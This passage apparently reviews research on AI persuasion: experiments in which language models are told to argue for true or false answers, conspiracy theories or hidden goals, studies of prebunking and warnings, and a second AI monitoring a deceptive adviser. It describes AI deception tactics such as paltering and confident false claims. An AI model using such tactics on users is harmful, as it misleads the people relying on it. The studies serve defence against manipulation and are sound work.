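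A single AI persuader gained little from having the truth on its side. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. For ordinary GPT-4o, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant for either version. Three of the four newer models in the last experiment also changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it.

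The AI did better with the truth on two other measures. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. An AI arguing against the theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while no model arguing for it raised that share by more than nine points. People may be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

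### Questions with a known answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In one, a sourdough starter doubles every day, and participants chose whether it reaches half its day-ten size on day nine, the correct answer, or day five. The participants in the first three experiments were university students, who got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

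Participants first answered every question and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. The adviser had instructions to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The first four conversations gave it a track record, and in the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer. The researchers counted how often participants switched answers.

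In Experiment 1, 123 students talked with GPT-4.5, and the fifth question was one they felt very unsure about. When the AI argued for the false answer, 82% switched to it, compared with 76% when it argued for the true answer. This difference could easily be chance. About 40% of people this unsure would be expected to switch at random, so the AI roughly doubled the rate whether or not it was right. Experiment 2, with 128 students, also found no advantage for the truth on the fifth question.

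Experiment 4 used questions on which people had felt confident (90% on average), and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. In this experiment, both kinds of adviser persuaded people more often when arguing for the true answer. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with the true answer and 33% with the false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's gap between true and false answers narrowly missed statistical significance, but it also did not differ significantly from the human gap, so the experiment doesn't show whether truth helps AI less than it helps people.

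Human advisers may simply be uncomfortable lying. They did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after getting the question right themselves, succeeding 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they had originally chosen the false answer.

### Confidence makes the difference

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 AI conversations from all four experiments. Overall, 81% of people accepted true answers and 71% accepted false ones, but this advantage for truth came almost entirely from people who had been confident. The table shows the switching rates their statistical model predicts.

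| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the AI argues for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, and the AI argues for the right answer | 83% | 77% |

If an AI argued against 100 people who were right and 100 who were wrong, all of them 50% confident, 18 of the first group would keep the right answer and 83 of the second would adopt it. The AI would change most people's minds, but the number of correct answers would rise only from 100 to 101. If everyone were 90% confident, it would rise to 117.

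This fits the conspiracy experiments, where the researchers chose theories that people were unsure about. It is also discouraging, because people mostly consult an AI about things they don't know. Participants in the four experiments were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong.

Conversation seems to matter too. In part of Experiment 3, the adviser either talked with the participant or just announced an answer. On the early questions, among people who never learned the right answers, the adviser persuaded 81% to accept true answers and 48% to accept false ones through conversation, compared with 25% and 32% by announcement alone. Arguing back apparently exposes some weaknesses in a false case, at least to someone who knows enough to challenge it.

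Part of the truth advantage may come from the AI advisers' tendency to concede when arguing for false answers, rather than from true claims being more persuasive. They conceded in 8% of the conversations where they argued for a false answer and in just one of the 1,467 where they argued for a true one. Without the conceded conversations, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence remains. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. If the truth advantage depends on concessions, it could disappear as models get better at following instructions.

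### A quiz with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) at first appears to show a much larger advantage for the truth. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Participants chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

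Those figures include everyone who would have given the same answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so most of the audience already agreed with a persuader arguing for the truth. The table compares each group with people who answered alone. Its last two columns divide the change in accuracy by the share of answers that could have changed in that direction. A follow-up study tested the DeepSeek v3 model with a partly different set of questions.

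| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With truthful persuasion | With deceptive persuasion | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

By this measure Claude was about twice as good at correcting an error as at creating one. Yet it lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when deceptive and raised it by only 12.2 points when truthful, because people started with more right answers than wrong ones. With equal amounts of truthful and deceptive persuasion, average accuracy would be 68.8%, a little below what people achieved alone. So a truth advantage in each conversation doesn't guarantee that a population becomes better informed, because when most people are already right about something, even a fairly weak deceiver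 can mislead many of them.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference from Experiment 1. Liu and colleagues asked, for instance, whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Someone who knows the answer is hard to talk out of it. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong, then gave each participant one on which that person was close to guessing. They also paid nothing for correct answers, which gave people less reason to resist. But a truth advantage doesn't require pay, since Jones and colleagues found one among confident participants without it.

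### Learning whom to distrust

Stafford's optimistic argument relies on people learning to distrust models that lie. The four experiments tested whether they do by varying the adviser's track record. The table shows how often people accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, grouped by how many of the first four it had answered correctly.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Average confidence beforehand | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
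|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied less on an AI that had misled them when they learned the right answer after each conversation, but without that feedback, the AI's record made no measurable difference. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was one that the participant had already answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 48% of participants to give up their correct answer, compared with 38% for an AI that had been right on all four. The difference was not statistically significant.

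Even feedback worked imperfectly. In Experiment 1, 61% of the people who had just watched the AI fail four times still took its advice on the fifth question, although this group later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They also couldn't tell whether the AI was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead. This matters because a user might forgive honest mistakes and keep using the system.

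People learned somewhat as the quiz went on. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't clearly change. After people had kept a correct answer with at least 80% confidence against Claude's advice, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of that gap may be because better-informed people resist more throughout, but there was no similar gap with human persuaders. Easy questions probably give people feedback on the adviser, since anyone who is certain that the answer is Neil Armstrong knows that an adviser arguing for Lassie is unreliable.

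Everyday persuasion more often resembles the experiments without feedback. Voters don't find out the next day whether their beliefs about a tax plan were right, and bad dietary advice may take years to show its effects. A dishonest model is most likely to lose its audience's trust on subjects where people can soon check the result, such as directions or recipes, and a persuader gives up little by being accurate about those.

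### How much a good argument is worth

Even a listener who reasons perfectly has a problem when good arguments are available for everything. Hearing a good argument for a claim is evidence that the claim is true only if good arguments are likelier to exist for true claims than for false ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the two probabilities:

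**new odds = old odds × P(good argument | claim true) ÷ P(good argument | claim false)**

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises the worry that a compelling case will stop being a reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose good arguments take skill and effort to produce, so that one exists for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Hearing one then triples the odds that a claim is true (0.9 ÷ 0.3), so a claim that seemed 50% likely becomes 75% likely. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 90%, hearing a good argument multiplies the odds by only about 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90), and the same claim goes from 50% to about 51% likely.

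Asking for the counterargument doesn't restore what is lost. When arguments were hard to produce, failing to find a good reply to a claim was informative. With the first set of figures, a good argument exists against 30% of true claims and 90% of false ones, because a good argument against a claim is a good argument for its opposite. Failing to find one therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7 (0.7 ÷ 0.1). The next table assumes that the arguments for and against a claim turn up independently.

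| | Costly arguments | Cheap arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the odds of a good argument for the claim | × 3 | × 1.06 |
| Effect on the odds of finding no good argument against it | × 7 | × 2 |
| True claims with a good case for them and none against | 63% | 9.5% |
| False claims with a good case for them and none against | 3% | 4.5% |

When arguments are hard to produce, a listener can identify most true claims by noticing which side has a decent case. Once they become easy to produce, nearly every claim has a good case on both sides, so the two cancel exactly and the listener knows no more than before. The numbers are invented, but giving both sides equal access to arguments shifts them in this direction by definition.

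The content of an argument can be evidence even when its existence is not. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers made a false statement in 94% of conversations in which they argued for a false answer and in 7% of those in which they argued for a true one. Anyone able to check every statement could therefore usually have told which answer was right.

Conspiracy theories are harder to check this way. When ordinary GPT-4o promoted a theory, 22.8% of its checkable claims were clearly false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. Someone who checked a single claim would probably find nothing wrong on either side. When Costello and colleagues told the model to stay accurate, the figures fell to 5.9% and 4.0%, but the model still raised belief in the conspiracies by about 4.6 points. They call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Checking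 the facts does little to expose it.

### Refusing to be persuaded

If a good argument is barely evidence, a listener might reasonably ignore it. Scott Alexander defends this policy in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and thought he was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so convincing that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. After reading the replies to the rebuttals, he believed Velikovsky again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

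Reading both sides at length only made him agree with whichever he had read last. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and whose theories contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless on this subject, and he decided to believe the archaeology professors. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he writes, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", which corresponds to a ratio of 1 in the formula.

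Alexander uses the policy only for notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He thinks most people should use it far more widely, because otherwise a politician, a crooked businessman or a smooth-talking partner could argue them into anything. Cheap AI makes nearly everyone that vulnerable on nearly every subject, since the AI that was compared with expert persuaders was more persuasive than elite debaters.

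Alexander admits that the policy protects whatever a person already believes, which in some circles means refusing to consider that astrology doesn't work. He also thinks that only people who never fully learn this helplessness can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory and adopted the policy would resist false arguments, but would also resist the AI conversations that have reduced such beliefs.

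The quiz results allow a rough estimate of when people do better by ignoring an AI persuader. Someone who ignored Claude would have scored about 70% whether it was truthful or deceptive. That is 12.2 points lower than they would have scored by listening when Claude was truthful, and 15.1 points higher when it was deceptive. Ignoring it therefore helps only if it is truthful less than about 55% of the time (15.1 ÷ 27.3). Most ordinary assistants surely do better than that on factual questions, so users who never listened to them would be worse informed. Ignoring a campaign's or a seller's chatbot could be the better choice. But in the experiments, people couldn't tell from the conversations alone which kind of adviser they were talking to.

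When a person adopts the policy also matters. Deciding to ignore clever arguments protects their old belief if they do it before meeting a persuader, but an hour afterwards it protects the new one, because they then ignore the rebuttal as another clever argument and the offset, *k*, is zero.

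## Warnings and refutations given in advance

People often keep relying on a false claim after they have accepted a correction. A warning or refutation given before they encounter the claim may keep them from believing it. It can also reach people who would never think to ask for counterarguments.

### McGuire's vaccine

The American psychologist William McGuire developed the best-known method in the early 1960s and called it inoculation. He studied beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Since people have never had to defend such beliefs, McGuire expected the beliefs to give way easily under attack, much as a body never exposed to a virus has no antibodies against it. A vaccine contains a virus too weak to cause illness but strong enough to set off the body's defences. McGuire's equivalent first warns people that others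 may attack their belief, which he called a threat, and then gives them a weakened argument against the belief together with its refutation.

In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared this treatment with the more obvious one of giving people reasons to hold the belief. Some students read supporting reasons, others read weakened objections and refutations, and all of them later read a full-strength attack. Among students who had read supporting reasons, beliefs fell almost as far as beliefs that had no defence. Students who had read refutations kept much more of their belief. Refutations also gave some protection against objections they had not mentioned, so the students had apparently gained more than answers to specific objections.

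John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in 2010. Inoculation made people more resistant to later attacks on their views than no treatment did, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. It also worked better than giving people reasons that supported their views.

Inoculation does not require the belief to be true, which makes it what Scott Alexander calls a symmetric weapon. A campaign's chatbot that raises weak objections and refutes them inoculates its user against the campaign's opponents, so a later counterargument would have a lower offset, *k*.

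### One argument or a whole technique

Later researchers applied McGuire's method to misinformation. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which people learned that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, and read facts that refuted the misinformation, before they saw it in full. The warning and the facts partly protected them. This kind of inoculation covers one issue, and its writer has to know what the persuader will say.

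Other researchers teach people to recognise techniques that misleading messages share across subjects. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, news articles that gave contrarians as much space as mainstream scientists lowered readers' estimates of how much climate scientists agree. Explaining the misleading technique beforehand reduced its influence.

The best-known training on manipulation techniques is *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. The player practises impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, attacks on opponents and trolling. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute version, covers misinformation about COVID-19.

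Technique training looks more practical against AI, because a chatbot can argue about any subject and nobody can refute every argument in advance. But AI persuaders rely mainly on making many specific claims, a technique the games don't cover, and a person trained to notice fearmongering would find little of it in such a conversation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) also cites research finding that issue-specific inoculation tends to have larger effects than technique training.

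### Better judgement or more suspicion

Researchers usually test this training by asking people to rate true and false headlines. If players call more false headlines false after the game, they may have become better at telling true from false (discrimination) or more willing to call any headline false (response bias). Researchers can separate the two using signal detection theory.

Suppose people flag 60% of false items and 20% of true ones. The usual measure of discrimination, *d*′, is:

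***d*′ = *z*(share of false items flagged) − *z*(share of true items flagged)**

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.253 and 20% into −0.842, so *d*′ is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10. The average of the *z* values for 60% and 20% measures readiness to flag. The table shows two possible results of training.

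| | False items flagged | True items flagged | Discrimination (*d*′) | Readiness to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After training that adds suspicion | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| After training that improves judgement | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | −0.08 |

Both kinds of training raise the share of false items that people catch from 60% to 75%, so researchers cannot distinguish them by testing only false items. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants and found that inoculation reduced the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations. It did not measure belief in true content, so the result is consistent with either kind of training.

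The difference is large in a conversation with a strong AI persuader, which might make about 7 false claims and 16 true ones. Before training, the people in the table would flag about 4 of the false claims and 3 of the true ones. With added suspicion, they would flag about 5 false claims and between 5 and 6 true ones, so more than half of the claims they flagged would be true.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, report that people already tend to be suspicious of news. They pooled 303 results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, but in 203 they made more errors about true news than about false news. Training that only adds suspicion would increase errors about true news, which are already more common.

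People can also aim their suspicion selectively. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat people's tendency to accept information that fits their views and reject information that doesn't as a third factor, separate from the ability to tell true from false and from general suspicion. A partisan who has learned to spot manipulation may spot it mainly in the other party's messages.

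### The dispute over inoculation games

Early studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* concentrated on false headlines, and some left the true ones out of their main analysis. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed data from five of these papers in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They measured discrimination, or how well people told true news from false, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). They measured response bias from −1 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more readiness to call items false. The table gives five of their results, with *Tetris* as the comparison game.

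| Game and year of the original paper | Participants | Discrimination, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Tetris*, 2020 | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| *Tetris*, 2021 | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

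Players became more suspicious, but in most samples their ability to tell true news from false barely changed. Players in the largest sample improved slightly, but that sample had no comparison group and saw only five headlines, three of them false ones the researchers had invented. In the 2021 study, players improved only on a test a week later, which used different headlines, and the *Tetris* players improved too.

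In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the 2020 experiment with more true posts, for a total of 353 participants. Among people who played *Bad News*, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts fell by 0.51. The players did not get better at telling true posts from false ones.

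*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest pooled study critical of prebunking, which means refuting misinformation in advance. It is a network meta-analysis, a method that compares several treatments at once, and it uses the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge information false but no better at telling false information from true. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, without making them more suspicious, so part of the problem may be that people do not try very hard.

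*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable information from unreliable information, without making them more suspicious overall.

Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, two leading advocates of inoculation, worked on this analysis, and van der Linden helped create *Bad News*. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the 33 experiments also come from their extended research group. He praises the open data and methods and says the analysis moved him toward thinking that inoculation works. But if the experiments share a flaw, such as using false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more experiments with the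 same flaw does not correct it.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Stafford also cites it as independent evidence against inoculation, which it did not test. In the United States, a fact-check that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in other false claims by 0.35 points on a four-point scale and belief in true claims by 0.11. People therefore became better overall at telling true claims from false ones, but most of the other treatments did not clearly produce this improvement. Belief in true claims also fell in Poland, while the effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from zero. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, all the effects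 had disappeared a week later. The study shows that talking about misinformation commonly makes people more suspicious as a side effect, but Graham and colleagues provide the better independent test of inoculation.

Some of the suspicion may come from how researchers run the tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association that van der Linden co-authored, suggests that people can become more suspicious when a test contains more false items than true ones. Graham and colleagues used 24 false posts and 8 true ones, so players had good reason to be suspicious of that set. However, the *Tetris* players saw the same mixture and became only slightly more suspicious, so the mixture alone does not explain the result.

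A few results suggest small gains in judgement. In an exploratory analysis in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one type of inoculation made people about a tenth of a standard deviation better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, without measurably changing their judgements of true statements. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues improved inoculation games by adding exercises that tell players whether they judged an item correctly, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. This fits the experiments in which people learned to distrust a misleading AI only when they found out the right answers.

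The two large pooled analyses contradict each other, and nobody has yet shown why. The safest reading is that the games make people more suspicious, and that any improvement in judgement is smaller and depends on the design of the training and the test.

### How long the protection lasts

Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 people in five experiments to see how quickly inoculation wears off. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the game *Bad News*, and a short video about emotional manipulation. Some people received a booster after about nine days. The table shows how much the treated groups differed from an untreated group, in standard deviations.

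| Treatment | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on one issue | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing. The game's figures come only from ratings of misleading posts, so they may include added suspicion of posts in general. The video's figures compare ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, so they come closer to measuring how well people tell the two apart.

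The inoculation text shows most clearly that inoculation can correct beliefs as well as protect them. People first estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and later read a misleading petition that suggested wide disagreement. Without inoculation, their average estimate fell by 4.8 percentage points. Among people who read the inoculation text before the petition, the average rose by 7.3 points, from about 85% to 92%, which made it more accurate.

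Forgetting seems to be the main reason the effects fade. The most effective booster for the video explained again how to spot emotional manipulation. A booster that only reminded people of the threat of misinformation did not noticeably raise their motivation to resist it. McGuire gave threat a central role, but people apparently also need to remember what to look for.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports longer protection in a field study on Instagram. The researchers showed a 19-second video about fearmongering to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. They later asked some users which of two techniques a made-up headline used. Of those who had watched the video, 60% chose correctly, compared with 38% of those who had not. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%.

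The study is weaker than its size suggests. The researchers could not assign users to groups at random, so they used birth months instead. They polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, who were probably more interested in the subject. At most about 1% of those polled answered. The poll asked a single question about a manipulative headline, so it cannot show whether viewers had also started to see fearmongering where there was none. Google, which runs campaigns of this kind, funded the study.

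Its figures on attention are still useful. About 12% of the users who saw the advertisement watched half of it. If the video caused the whole 21-point difference, and only those viewers benefited, the average gain among everyone who saw the advertisement was about 2.6 points. But at $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign cost only about 16 cents for each person who watched half the video, while Chen and colleagues paid at least $2.39 for each conversation with their political chatbot.

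### Warning people about AI persuaders

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a simpler measure than inoculation, a warning without any refutation, against persuasive chatbots. Their paper, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue.

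In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The model argued against the participant's view, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle of the scale. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which conclusion the model had been told to promote.

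Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Naming the model's goal in the warning added no measurable benefit. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on the 100-point scale, and the warning that named the goal reduced it by 3.5. This is useful for people writing warnings, since outsiders rarely know what a particular chatbot has been told to argue.

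When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced persuasion by only about 2 points out of 100, because some of the conversations had not moved people far to begin with. However, the warning's effect on actual persuasion may have been larger than 48%. People who start with an extreme answer often give a more moderate one the second time, whoever they have talked to, and a warning would not prevent that change.

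A more serious limitation is that every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, on issues where both sides have reasonable arguments. Nobody tested whether the warning also weakens true and useful persuasion, such as a chatbot's answer to a false rumour about vaccines. Orchinik and Rand find some reassurance in the small drop in general trust in AI, which was 0.8 points out of 100 and not statistically significant. But people can report the same trust in AI as before and still dismiss an accurate argument in the next conversation. Early studies of inoculation games also neglected the effect on belief in accurate information, and older evidence on it is discouraging. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 study by Katherine Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

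One earlier result suggests that good evidence may still persuade people who have been warned. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief in conspiracy theories fell nearly as much when people knew the AI would try to change their minds as when they didn't. But that notice may have been milder than Orchinik and Rand's, which said that the information might be slanted.

In the quiz with Claude, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1. Suppose a warning halves both effects. If the AI is truthful nine times out of ten, the average gain in accuracy falls from 9.5 points to 4.7. If it is truthful only one time in ten, the average loss falls from 12.4 points to 6.2. A warning therefore helps people talking to a campaign's chatbot but harms people talking to a good assistant, unless it reduces deceptive persuasion more than truthful persuasion.

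### Training and labels

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson. Participants acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers, and then chose between replies to earn a reward, as models do when developers train them on human preferences. The lesson included examples of persuasive and manipulative messages. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

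Each of the 274 participants then interacted with a chatbot that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels, some of them labeled "Featured". The lesson lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%. If half of the untrained people would have been persuaded, about 37% of the trained ones would be. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in the odds could be as small as 4%.

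Success rates fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, which suggests the lesson made people more suspicious in general. Among the people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Few people in each group paid anything, and the lesson may have changed which people paid, so these differences are weak evidence of better judgement.

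Labels that identify a message as written by AI require less effort from readers than a lesson does, and they seem to achieve less. Fan and colleagues cite research by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), among others, showing that such labels do not reliably reduce a message's influence. Cheng and colleagues found the same in their experiment on flattering advice. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better than labels because it told readers that the writer might have a motive and might be leaving things out, although no experiment here compared the two directly. Most people who talk to a chatbot already know that it is an AI, so a label gives them little new information.

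### A warning or a counterargument on request

A big advantage of warnings is that users don't have to ask for them. Suppose a chatbot would move its users 10 points on average. If every user first reads a warning that works as well as Orchinik and Rand's did, the average shift is 5.2 points. If instead one user in ten asks for a counterargument afterwards, and it undoes the whole shift in those users, the average is 9 points. For counterarguments to match the warning, nearly half of users would have to ask for them.

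But a campaign or a scammer will not add a warning to its own chatbot unless the law requires it, and perhaps not even then. If an advertisement delivers the warning instead and reaches 12% of people, as the Instagram video did, the average shift falls only to about 9.4 points, even if they all remember it when the conversation starts. The makers of honest assistants are the most likely to display a warning voluntarily, but their users need it least. People who see the same notice every day may also stop reading it, which single-conversation experiments cannot test.

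A general warning also doesn't refute any specific claim. If a chatbot tells someone that a limit on new building will double rents, a warning may make them believe it a little less, along with everything else the chatbot said. They still do not know which claims are false or what the chatbot left out. A counterargument can show them that the chatbot's figure on rents is wrong and its figure on open land is right. Issue-specific inoculation can do this in advance, but only for arguments that its designers anticipated. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report mixed results from studies that compare refuting a claim before people meet it with correcting it afterwards, so refuting it in advance does not guarantee a larger effect.

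A warning could make up for its vagueness if it prompted people to look for the specific answer. The Instagram study gives a rough idea of how often that happens. Users who had watched the video were about three times as likely as others to click a link to learn more about manipulation, but they still clicked only about three of every thousand times the link appeared.

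## Counterarguments that arrive unasked

Few people look for counterarguments, even after a warning, but they can receive them without asking. A second AI can advise a user during a conversation with the first, a website can attach a correction to a public post, or an AI can reply to the post. Each method raises the counterargument's reach, *h*, but also reaches people who had no mistaken belief to correct.

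### A second adviser in the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions, each after a chat with an AI adviser. They chose which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. The adviser was honest for two of the decisions and had a hidden goal for the other two. Some participants also had a second AI, which read the conversation and could send them private advice but could not block the adviser's messages.

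Misleading advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without the second adviser and 30.4% of the time with it. The second adviser cut their success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks and by 19 points in the hiring task, where the difference could be due to chance. It was a weaker model than the one it was monitoring, so this protection may not require the best model available.

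Some people would presumably have picked the worse option without an adviser, but the study had no group that could show how many. If a fifth of participants would have, the misleading advisers changed 45.4% of decisions and the second adviser undid 35 points of that, an offset (*k*) of about 0.77.

When the first adviser was honest, the second one lowered the share of good decisions by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it reinforced people's existing worries about the worst case and sometimes flagged honest advice about average returns as suspicious. False alarms about file access did less damage because people usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading one particular file.

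Whether the protection is worth this cost depends on how many advisers are misleading. The table applies the two averages to 100 decisions.

| Share of advisers that mislead | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 8.2 | −6.4 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 4.3 | 13.2 |

The break-even point is about one misleading adviser in five. By this calculation, a second adviser would do more harm than good alongside an ordinary assistant that is nearly always honest, but would be well worth having alongside a seller's chatbot. But the calculation gives every decision equal weight, and many people would accept several overcautious choices to avoid one scam. The 8.6 points also come from only about 240 decisions, so the true figure could be quite different.

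Wachowiak and colleagues don't know whether the second adviser helped through its specific advice, through the alarm it raised or simply by being there. If it helped mainly by raising the alarm, it was closer to a well-timed warning than to a counterargument.

### Showing users the tactics

An interface called DISARM labels the persuader's tactics instead of offering a counterargument. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 488 people who asked an AI for advice about a subject they felt unsure of. The AI was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. After its third reply, people with the interface saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw labels on replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it.

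People without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with the interface also trusted the AI's intentions less (3.5 against 5.0 out of 7). Their intention to follow the AI's advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of its ethics and reliability.

The labels seldom led people to ask for the other side. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages sent by 238 people with the interface, and 40.5% of the messages showed no resistance. Only 106 asked for a balanced or alternative view, and 21 asked for sources or proof. Even if each of those 106 messages came from a different person, more than half of the 238 people never asked for another view, although the interface had marked their conversation as manipulative.

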